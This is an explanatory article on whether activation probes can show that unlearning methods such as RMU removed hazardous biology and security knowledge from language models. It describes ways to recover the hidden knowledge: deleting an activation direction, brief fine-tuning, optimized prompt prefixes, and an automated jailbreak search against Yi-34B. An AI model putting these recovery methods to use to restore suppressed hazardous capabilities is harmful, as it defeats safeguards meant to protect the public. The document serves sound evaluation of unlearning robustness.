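# When activation probes say knowledge is gone but behavior shows it is still there

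## What a probe reads and where a model stores what it knows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to test whether they can read some piece of information from them. When a developer has tried to make a model forget something dangerous or private, an auditor can use a probe to check the model's activations as well as its answers. A probe that does no better than guessing can suggest that the knowledge is gone, but the model may still have it.

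That conclusion can be wrong. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-option questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, along with a method for making models forget such material. The treated models answered the biology and security questions at close to chance level, and probes on their activations did only slightly better than chance. Later that year, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested models treated with the deletion methods then current by training them a little further on some of the supposedly deleted facts. The models then answered questions about other deleted facts, which could not be inferred from the first set, with 88% of their original accuracy. Because the extra training did not contain those other facts, they must still have been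 in the models, somewhere the earlier tests did not reach.

### Weights, activations and the lookup of a fact

A model's weights are its stored parameters, often billions of numbers, which stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with the input. Probes read activations, but any knowledge a model keeps between conversations has to be in its weights.

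Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the token's current numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this out as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. At layer 20, the sum equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the attention and MLP parts of the first 20 layers have added. Most probes in this field read the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

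*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how a fact gets from the weights into that stream in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The researchers used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple", and measured the effect of switching off parts of the computation. First, the early MLPs add a wide range of information associated with the subject at the position of its last token. Cancelling those MLP updates in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related words that could be read at that position by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. Then, in the upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the wanted attribute from the subject information.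 Before this final step, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average among all the words that the subject's activations pointed to.

This account is approximate. Attention extracted the answer in about 68% of GPT-2's queries, and Geva and colleagues' method of translating intermediate activations into words gives only a rough view of their contents. The account still implies that a researcher who reads the wrong position, or the right one a few layers too early, can miss an answer that the model is about to give. The lookup also needs a trigger, so while a model processes a bread recipe, there is no reason to expect "Apple" anywhere in its activations, even though its weights still store the fact that Apple owns Beats Music.

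### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a model had only two activations at the chosen layer and position, and every question had two options, A and B. To train the probe, a researcher runs a few hundred questions through the model, records the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights and constant until its predictions match the correct answers as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. If the trained probe has weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5, a question that produces activations of 1.0 and 0.3 scores 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, which the logistic function converts into a 77% probability for A. Activations of 0.1 and 0.9 score −1.2, or 23% for A, so the probe picks B.

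Real probes have thousands of weights, often more than there are training questions. They can fit the training answers even when the activations are unrelated to them, so only accuracy on new questions counts as evidence. The baseline for that accuracy is chance, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four.

Suppose the probe gets 108 of 200 fresh questions right, or 54%. Guessing gives 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so nobody would report this as a detection. It is a null probe result, an accuracy not clearly better than chance. But the usual 95% interval around 54% extends to about 61%, the accuracy a probe would reach if it could read the answers to roughly a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest. A small test set makes this interval wide, so a null result is easy to get even when the probe can read some of the answers.

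High probe scores can also mislead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags, which a probe can only do by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on this control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe memorizes so well that its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

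A probe may also succeed because the input alone reveals the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) revisited published probes that separate true statements from false ones and tested how well simple counts of letters and words in the statements do the same. On statements comparing two numbers, the counts alone reached 97 to 99%, so a probe's success there shows little about the model. When Garg trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the counts fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes' success on the translations is hard to explain unless something in the activations tracks truth.

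### Usable information

Why does failure deserve less trust than success? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that makes the reason precise. Let Y be what one wants to predict, such as the correct option, let X be the activations, and let V be a family of decoders, for instance all linear probes. A decoder's loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can reach when it sees the activations, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the lowest it can reach without them. The usable information is the drop in loss:

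I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

With four equally likely options and logarithms to base 2, the loss without activations is 2 bits. If the best decoder in the family always puts a probability of 50% on the right option, the loss is 1 bit, so the activations hold 1 bit of usable information for that family. If the best decoder can do no better than 25% on each option, the activations hold no information that the family can use.

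The subscript V matters because how much information is usable depends on the reader's computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. For a reader with unlimited computing power, the encrypted text contains everything the plain text does, and in that limiting case their quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. If the reader cannot break the cipher, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the text adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it creates usable information. The later layers of a network can likewise create usable information from what the earlier layers pass on.

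A linear probe can fail completely even when the encoding is simple. Suppose two activations are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is A when their signs agree and B when they differ. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than ignoring both activations and always predicting 50–50, so the usable information for linear probes is exactly zero. A decoder that multiplies the two activations gets every answer right. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

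Once the researcher has ruled out memorization and giveaways in the text, one successful probe is enough to show that the information is present. A failed probe is weaker evidence of absence, because the result applies only to one family of decoders, at one layer and one token position, on the inputs the researcher chose. It does not even rule out every decoder in that family, since training may miss the best one. *Conditional probing* (2021) treats a probe's measured loss as an estimate of H_V(Y | X), so when training misses the best decoder, the estimate puts the usable information too low.

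Researchers were not always this cautious. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema in which "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". A 2017 paper by Adi and colleagues made the same inference but weakened it in parentheses to "not encoded in a useful way". The caution is now standard, and Barez and colleagues list it as an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

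A stronger decoder only partly closes the gap between failing to find a fact and showing that the model no longer has it. Even an ideal decoder that read every layer and position would read only activations, and a fact that the input never triggers does not appear in them. Concluding that the fact is gone requires an inference from the activations on some inputs to the weights, and no improvement to the decoder can justify that inference.

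### Unlearning, and the model that forgot Harry Potter

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It normally uses a forget set of text that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents what should stay unchanged. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

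Such training can either hide knowledge or remove it. Knowledge is hidden if someone can still recover it from the weights without teaching it again, and removed if nobody can. Recovery has to exclude reteaching because any capable model can learn a fact again from a text that contains it. Deeb and Roger therefore tested their models on facts other than the ones they had trained on.

A model's answers don't reliably show which state it is in. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proves that information can be fully present inside a model and invisible in everything it outputs. This can happen when the information lies along a direction in the activations that does not affect the model's last step, which turns activations into output probabilities.

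In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that replaced terms specific to the books with generic ones. They had GPT-4 score the model's continuations for familiarity with the books, and the score dropped by 77%. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) then put the model through a wider set of tests. Some results supported the original claim. Prompts in Spanish and Russian, for example, did not recover knowledge of the books. But fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, brought the familiarity score close to that of the original Llama-2. On 1,239 trivia questions, the model was only a little worse than the original at choosing between two options, and it was better at writing short answers. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the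 training had mostly taught the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary, which a reply of "A" or "B" does not require.

They also trained probes on the two-option questions, one for each layer, using the residual stream at the last token. On questions with easy wrong answers, linear probes were about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On questions with more plausible wrong answers, probes on the unlearned model were slightly less accurate than those on the original, but still beat the original model's answers. A second type of probe, which learns without seeing the correct answers, was unstable from layer to layer and barely matched the accuracy of the models' answers on the questions with more plausible wrong answers.

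The linear probes may have succeeded partly because of the wording. The easy wrong answers had less to do with Harry Potter, and a classifier might spot some of them from the text alone. Lynch and colleagues compared the probes with the models' answers, not with a text-only baseline like Garg's. But wording clues would help the probes equally on both models, and the small effect of unlearning matters most here.

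Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, later found the same pattern with skills. They trained Llama 2 on random answers to make it forget how to do 21 multiple-choice tasks. On some, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, its answers to new questions became uninformative, but linear probes on its activations performed the tasks about as well as before.

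In these cases probes detected knowledge that no longer appeared in the outputs, so they came to be seen as the stricter test. Li and colleagues, whose paper came out about a week after the Harry Potter evaluation, ran probes because a model may retain knowledge that its answers don't show. The probes came back near chance, and they took this as a sign that their method did more than mask the knowledge. That was reasonable on the evidence of early 2024, but the earlier probe results came from a different kind of training. The Harry Potter training worked on the model's outputs and left its activations largely unchanged, so the knowledge was easy to detect with a linear probe. Li and colleagues' method trains the activations themselves, so the earlier results are little guide to how well a probe will work after it.

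## RMU, the unlearning method that passed the probe test

Li and colleagues named their method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It fine-tunes a model so that its activations in an early layer change greatly on text about a hazardous subject but barely change on other text. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) still describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods, so its probe result matters beyond the 2024 models on which it was obtained.

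### Training toward a random vector

RMU needs two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference while the other trains. The researcher chooses a layer, ℓ, and draws a random vector u with one entry for each activation in that layer. Every entry comes from the range 0 to 1, and a rescaling gives the vector a length of 1. A number c sets how long the target should be. The forget loss is the squared distance between the trained copy's activations at layer ℓ and c times u:

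L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens

The same u serves for the whole training run, so every token of hazardous text moves toward the same point. A retain loss holds the activations on Wikipedia text where the frozen copy has them:

L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_frozen‖² over retain-set tokens

Training minimizes L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets how heavily changes on ordinary text are penalized. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. For the larger Yi-34B they used layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350, and for Mixtral-8x7B they used layer 7, c = 300 and α = 1,600. To remove two subjects, they alternated updates between biology text and computer security text. They tried runs of 150 to 500 updates, which is very short for language-model training.

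Neither loss involves a question, an answer or next-word prediction. Li and colleagues also kept the WMDP questions out of training because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject from only a sample of texts about it.

RMU trains only the MLPs in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, ℓ is 7, so RMU edits layers 5, 6 and 7 and leaves the other 29 layers unchanged. Li and colleagues saw the possible implication, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

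The random direction simplifies an earlier version of the method, which steered activations toward what a novice's might look like. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that the direction hardly mattered. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides further evidence that the target need not relate to biology. It replaced u with a vector associated with truthful answers, and the model still unlearned and also did better on a test of truthfulness.

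### What the treated models could still answer

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Li and colleagues measured before and after RMU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects. Guessing gives 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
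| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

In 2024, RMU lowered biology accuracy much more than the three other methods tested. The best of those brought Zephyr-7B down only to 43.8%, and also reduced its MMLU score to 51.2%. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) later reported 28.0% biology accuracy for an RMU model, compared with 64.5% for the original, but its tests also show that attacks can restore much of the accuracy.

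Li and colleagues called these scores near random, which fairly describes the drop, but the scores are not at chance. Guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would give 25%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, and 31.2% is five standard errors above that. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the drop from 63.7% to 31.2% means it went from knowing about 52% of the answers to knowing about 8%. Part of that 8% may come from wrong options that anyone could eliminate.

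The damage also spread to neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and on computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%, while its college biology score fell by only five points. Shkabrii and colleagues ran a more precise test. They taught a small model the occupation and university major of 1,024 fictitious people, then used RMU to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. Accuracy on the occupations fell to near chance, as intended, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, and tuning RMU's layer and settings did not close the gap. A method that deleted individual facts should have been able to spare the majors. RMU seems to detect a kind of text and disrupt whatever the model computes on it.

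### The probe experiment

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of the treated models to predict whether the correct option was A, B, C or D. They did this at every layer, using half of the questions in each subject for training and the other half for testing. For both subjects and both model sizes they plotted, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

A second test seemed to confirm the paper's conclusion that RMU does more than mask knowledge. The test used an automated attack that searches for a string of nonsense tokens which, when added to a prompt, makes the model comply. The attack succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU-treated version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, the test covered only one prompt per subject.

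Splitting the 1,273 questions in half leaves about 637 for training the probe and 636 for testing it. Guessing on 636 questions gives 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. A probe that could read a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 32.5%, more than four standard errors above chance, so the test set was large enough to detect a modest success. But a result "slightly better than chance" is weak evidence with a test set this small, because when dozens of layers are tested, at least one will score two or three points above 25% by luck.

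The training half is the weaker one. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per position at each layer, so a four-way linear probe has 16,388 weights and constants to fit with 637 questions. With so few training questions, the probe's accuracy on new ones depends on how strong the answer signal is relative to the many other differences between questions, and a faint signal could easily get lost.

The label is also a problem because it is the letter of the correct option, which depends on the arbitrary order of the options. For the letter to appear in the activations, the model has to recall the relevant biology, compare it with four options and connect the match to a letter. A model that recalls the biology but fails at the comparison gives the same probe result as one that recalls nothing. This is one reason later researchers turned to decoders that write out an answer in words.

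Testing every layer also adds less evidence than the number of layers suggests, because RMU doesn't change the earliest ones. In Zephyr-7B, it leaves layers 0 to 4 and everything before them unchanged, so their activations on any question are identical to the original model's. A probe on those layers would therefore score the same on both models. The original answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, so a model can know the material even if probes on those layers score near chance. The same holds for the first 13 layers of Yi-34B.

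Only probes on the later layers could have distinguished the two models, and a similar experiment offers a comparison for those layers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four-way probes on half of the WMDP questions, using the scores a model gives to possible next tokens instead of its internal activations. On the original Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, the probes recovered a substantial share of the correct letters. So training probes on half of the questions can work when the answer is strongly represented.

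Liu and colleagues then applied their own unlearning method, which changes no weights. A separate classifier spots prompts on the forbidden subject, and the system adds noise to the numbers that represent those prompts at the model's input. Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy fell to 24.7%, its MMLU score did not change, and the probes dropped to chance on all three models. Liu and colleagues correctly concluded that their method resists probing. But the weights still held every fact, and anyone with access to them could skip the classifier, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Corrupting the input was enough to produce a null probe result, and RMU does something similar a few layers into the model.

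### A shift that the probe can absorb

The obvious explanation for the failed probe is that a huge random vector drowns out the signal. For a linear probe, that explanation is wrong as it stands. Suppose RMU did nothing except add the same vector c·u to the activations h on every hazardous question. A probe with weights w and constant b would then compute

w·(h + c·u) + b = w·h + (b + c·w·u)

The part in brackets is the same for every question, so training can cancel it by adjusting the constant b. The earlier probe, with weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5, gave activations of 1.0 and 0.3 a score of 1.2. If both activations rise by 10, the score becomes 2 × 11.0 − 10.3 − 0.5 = 11.2. Changing the constant to −10.5 brings the score back to 1.2, and the same change restores the original score for every other question.

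This works only if the probe is trained on shifted activations, as it was in Li and colleagues' experiment. Shkabrii and colleagues trained their probes on retained text and then applied them to forgotten text. A shift that appears only on the forgotten text can make such probes inaccurate, because they couldn't learn the new constant during training.

RMU's forget loss does more than shift the activations, however. Shkabrii and colleagues show that it splits exactly into two parts. Up to a constant factor, and with m tokens whose activations z₁ to z_m have the mean z̄:

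L_forget = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + average of ‖z_j − z̄‖²

The first part moves the mean activation to the target. The second brings the tokens' activations closer together. If training drove the second part to zero, every hazardous token would have the same activations at layer ℓ. Later layers would then receive the same input whatever the question was, and no probe could read anything from them.

Training probably does not get that far. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the target is (10, 0). The loss for each token is 81 + 4 = 85. Adding 9 to the first activation of both tokens moves their mean to the target and cuts the loss to 4. The tokens are then at (10, 2) and (10, −2), and the second activation separates them as well as before. Even if training then shrank the 2s to 0.2, a probe could compensate with weights ten times as large. The smaller difference would be harder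 to find with few training questions, but it would disappear only if the two tokens' activations became identical.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between u and the activations of an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With c at 5 or 10, the similarities on hazardous text peaked near 1.0. But Dang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a passage before comparing them with u, which cancels the differences between tokens. The result is therefore good evidence that the mean reached its target, but much weaker evidence about the spread around the mean. Even a similarity near 1 leaves room for other content. At 0.99, the part of a vector at right angles to u still has 14%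 of the vector's length.

### A lookup that never runs

The shift alone cannot stop the probe from working, and the collapse is probably incomplete, so neither seems to fully explain why the probe found so little in the later layers. The most likely explanation is that the original model computes the correct letter in those layers, and the disturbance at layer 7 prevents that computation.

This happens because the models that Li and colleagues used divide the residual stream's activations by their root mean square before each attention or MLP step, so the input to every step has about the same overall size. If one component of the stream becomes very large, this division makes all the others small.

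A toy model with four activations illustrates the consequence. The first activation lies along u and starts at 0. The second and third are each +1 or −1 and represent two features of the question. The correct option is A when they are equal and B when they differ. The fourth is empty until a later layer writes the answer there. That layer has two neurons. One adds the normalized second and third activations, subtracts 1, and outputs the result only if it is positive. The other does the same after reversing the signs of both activations.

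In the original model, the stream might be (0, 1, 1, 0). Its root mean square is 0.71, so normalization turns each 1 into 1.41. The first neuron computes 1.41 + 1.41 − 1 = 1.83 and writes the result to the fourth activation. When both features are −1, the second neuron writes 1.83 there. When the features differ, they cancel, so neither neuron fires and the fourth activation stays at 0. Any linear probe after this layer can read the answer from the fourth activation.

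Now suppose RMU sets the first activation to 10. The stream becomes (10, 1, 1, 0), with a root mean square of 5.05, and normalization shrinks the two 1s to 0.20. The first neuron computes 0.20 + 0.20 − 1 = −0.60 and outputs 0. The same happens for every other combination of features, so the fourth activation stays at 0 on all questions. A linear probe after this layer can correct for the constant 10, but it then has only two activations whose signs agree or differ. It cannot separate those two cases, so it scores at chance. The features are still in the stream and the neurons that would combine them have not changed, so setting the first activation back to 0 restores the answer.

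The MLPs in Zephyr-7B are less abrupt than the toy model because they multiply two smooth functions of their normalized input instead of applying a hard threshold. When that input is small, making it seven times smaller, as in the toy model, makes the product roughly fifty times smaller but not zero. Such a layer would still write a faint trace of the answer, which a probe trained on 637 questions would be unlikely to detect. The slight excess over chance that Li and colleagues found could come from such a trace or from luck.

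RMU would also disrupt attention. In Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer from the subject's position. Attention selects a position by comparing the activations at different positions. If all the tokens of a hazardous question carry nearly the same large vector, those comparisons would do little to distinguish the subject from the other tokens.

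### How much of this researchers have measured

Two groups have measured the growth of the activations directly. In Yi-34B, Li and colleagues found that activations on hazardous text grew sharply in length after about 200 updates, while those on general biology papers and ordinary computing text stayed close to their original length. In Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues found that activations in the early layers start shorter than c = 6.5 and grow toward it during training.

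They also found that RMU works when it targets layers 3 to 10 and largely fails from layer 11 on, where the activations are already longer than 6.5 before training and barely change. When they set the target length to five times the activations' original length, unlearning worked in most layers, and average biology accuracy for layers 11 to 31 was 15.6 points lower than with standard RMU. This fits the normalization account well, since in that account the effect depends on the size of the random vector relative to everything else in the stream.

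Dang and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by adding a fixed disturbance to the activations leaving layer 7 and measuring the relative change in the output of later layers. In the RMU model, the change in layer 8 was minimal. This is expected with normalization, because a small difference added to a very large vector nearly vanishes in the next layer's input. The RMU model also gave lower scores to the tokens it generated, as expected when later layers work from an uninformative input.

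The attack on Yi-34B probably failed for the same reason. The attack chooses its nonsense tokens by calculating how a change in each token would affect the output. Dang and colleagues show that if the activations on hazardous text stay close to c·u whatever the tokens are, this calculation returns values near zero, so the search can't tell which tokens to choose. If so, the same disturbance at one layer affected both the probe and the attack, and their results don't independently confirm each other. Neither tested what the untouched layers above could do without that disturbance.

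It is an inference that those layers would otherwise have looked up the answer, because the measurements describe what enters the later layers and how confident the output is but do not follow a single fact through the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers theoretical support for the view that RMU's changes are shallow. It argues that RMU pushes largely along the directions in which activations already vary most, and that such changes are easy to reverse.

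RMU may also have destroyed some knowledge. It rewrote MLPs in three early layers, and Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add much of what a model knows about a subject. Any biology stored in those three MLPs could be permanently lost. A probe on the treated model would score near chance whether the facts were lost in layers 5 to 7 or remained intact but unused in later layers. Telling these cases apart requires removing the random vector from the residual stream and testing what the model can then answer.

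## Recovering what RMU had hidden

In July 2024, four months after RMU's release, two researchers carried out this test on the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B that the method's developers had published. They first ran the treated model and the original on a few hazardous prompts. The two models' activations at the last token began to differ sharply at the output of layer 7, RMU's target layer. The researchers then removed the direction of that difference from the treated model's activations, without further training. The edited model regained about 71% of the biology accuracy it had lost to RMU and about 45% of the lost computer security accuracy.

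### Finding a direction and deleting it

Researchers call this technique direction ablation. To find the direction, they run both models on the same hazardous prompts, average each model's activations over the prompts, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the difference in means. Dividing it by its own length gives a vector r of length 1. To delete r from activations h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

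h_new = h − (h·r) r

Suppose two questions produce activations of (2, 1) and (−1, 2) in the original model, and RMU adds (6, 8) to both, giving (8, 9) and (5, 10). The average moves from (0.5, 1.5) to (6.5, 9.5), so the difference in means is (6, 8). Dividing it by its length, 10, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). For the first question, h·r = 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 12, and subtracting 12r = (7.2, 9.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the second question, h·r = 11, and the result is (−1.6, 1.2). Applying the same deletion to the original activations gives the same two results, so the deletion fully removes the added vector. But it also removes the original activations' components along r, which were 2 and 1.

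Deleting one direction from a model with 4,096 activations per position usually does little damage. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) give the formula for the damage in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. If a useful feature's direction has cosine similarity ρ with the deleted direction, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the feature's squared length survives. A random direction like RMU's should have a cosine similarity near zero with almost every feature, so deleting it should leave almost every feature nearly intact. RMU uses a separate random vector for each subject, so the researchers found one direction for biology and one for computer security and deleted both throughout the model.

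This kind of edit provides evidence about the weights that a probe can't provide. The vector r is the same for every question, so it carries no information about which option is right. If accuracy rises, the information that identifies the right answers must come from the model's own weights.

A larger output alone would not count as recovery. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to stop reporting one feature, then tried two edits that both raised the suppressed output. They scored each edit by how well the output separated inputs with the feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring one constant to its earlier value raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815. Discarding the sign of the suppressed signal lowered it to 0.159, because the output grew most when the feature was absent. Multiple-choice accuracy guards against this kind of false recovery,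 since a model made to favor one letter still scores about 25%.

### Answers that no layer showed

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens, a way of reading a model's activations, with several recovery methods on the same RMU checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). The logit lens takes the residual stream after a given layer and passes it to the model's final step, skipping the layers in between. The researchers took whichever of A, B, C and D scored highest as the answer. The logit lens needs no training questions, so it avoids the shortage of training data that weakened Li and colleagues' probe.

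On the original Zephyr-7B, the logit lens could read correct answers at layer 19, and its accuracy at the best layer was 66.2%. On the RMU version, its accuracy at the best layer was 31.8%, close to the 29.9% that model scored when answering normally.

Łucki and colleagues then applied direction ablation, but computed a separate difference in means for each layer. Biology accuracy rose to 64.7%. It had been 64.4% before unlearning, a difference well within sampling error for 1,273 questions, so the recovery was complete. MMLU accuracy barely changed. Removing the directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had trained, was enough for full recovery, and removing the direction at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%. The later layers, which RMU had not changed, could therefore still retrieve the answers once the disturbance from the earlier layers was removed.

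Fine-tuning on ten examples from a retain set of general biology papers also raised the model's accuracy to 61.6%. That was about 400 more correct answers, far more than the model could have learned from ten examples on other topics. Placing optimized text before the question raised accuracy to 53.9% without changing the model.

Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on Zephyr-7B after two treatments that train on outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety-training method, taught the model to prefer a refusal over the correct answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) only trains the model away from the correct answer, and they added a retain loss to protect its other abilities. The table gives biology accuracy in percent.

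| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Directions deleted at every layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The RMU model recovered the most knowledge under both direction ablation and fine-tuning, even though the logit lens had found the least in it and the most in the DPO model. Three treatments of one model can't establish a general rule, but they show that a lower reading doesn't always mean that less knowledge is left. A plausible explanation is that the DPO model still computes many of the answers in its middle layers, where the logit lens can detect them, and suppresses them later. RMU would instead interfere before the lookup, which leaves the logit lens nothing to detect but is easy to reverse.

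Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, which resisted recovery best. However, NPO also damaged the model more, lowering MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. Deleting directions lowered it further, to 45.6%. By Samanta and colleagues' formula, the second drop could happen if the deleted directions overlap with features the model needs. In that case, the deletion would also limit the biology score. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored biology accuracy for all three treatments.

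### The part that one direction left behind

The July 2024 test had left 29% of the lost biology accuracy and 55% of the lost security accuracy unrecovered. The two researchers concluded that RMU floods the residual stream with a random vector at a shallow level, and that at a deeper level it keeps the knowledge inaccessible even after the vector is removed. They had also noticed that the edited model wrote fluent answers that differed from the original's. On one biology question, it wrote that there was no answer, although the original had given one.

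They suggested a possible mechanism. RMU's code changes only the output side of each MLP neuron it trains. Training would make neurons that respond to hazardous text output the random vector instead of their original contribution, which the model would lose permanently. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

Łucki and colleagues' results count against most of this deeper level. They report 54.2% for the single-direction edit, and deleting a separate direction at each layer recovered ten more points, again without changing any weights. On computer security, the treated model had fallen from 42.6% to 27.7%. Per-layer deletion brought it back to 41.6%, recovering 93% of the loss, compared with 45% for the single-direction edit. The shift probably differs from layer to layer, so a single direction misses part of it. The two groups also used different prompts to find their directions,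 which may explain some of the gap. The model could answer about as many WMDP questions as before without whatever the neurons in layers 5 to 7 had lost.

These directions came from a comparison with the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. Łucki and colleagues therefore also computed directions from the RMU model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions and harmless text. This gave 54.6% when the harmless text was MMLU questions and 52.5% when it was Wikipedia articles. Activations on biology questions and Wikipedia articles differ because of the subject as well as the random vector, so deleting the difference may also remove features that the model uses for biology. This may explain part of the shortfall. MMLU accuracy fell by three to five points after these edits, which fits that explanation.

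RMU's developers could reply that they had never claimed protection against such edits. Li and colleagues mainly considered attackers who use a model through its owner's interface and see only its outputs. The owner can apply RMU just before making the model available, so nobody can fine-tune it afterward. Li and colleagues therefore excluded later fine-tuning from their threat model, and their tests had shown that fine-tuning on the forget set could undo RMU. One of the developers made the same point in response to the July 2024 test, and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

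This is a fair defense of RMU as a safeguard for closed models, but it doesn't support the conclusion that Li and colleagues drew from the probe. They trained the probe to find out whether the knowledge was still in the model, and an attacker who sees only outputs couldn't train a probe either. Li and colleagues also proposed unlearning for models whose weights anyone can download, while acknowledging that it doesn't stop users from retraining those models. Those users can also edit the activations.

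### Six more checkpoints, and what they wrote

In 2026 a researcher repeated the direction test on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model answered 73.2% of the biology questions correctly. The RMU version rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 57% of its loss. A variant of RMU recovered 61%, a version treated with NPO 64%, and one trained to give "I don't know" answers 19%. The other two showed no confirmed recovery. Deleting random directions had no significant effect, so the gains depended on the particular direction. For the four methods unrelated to RMU, the researcher tried 16 combinations of layers and averaging methods and reported the best, which biases the results toward recovery. This makes the seven-point gain of the "I don't know" model less certain than the others.

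For the RMU variant, the researcher could also check whether the model was refusing to answer. Deleting the direction that controls refusals cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Biology accuracy did not improve, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points, so refusal does not hide the knowledge, at least in that checkpoint.

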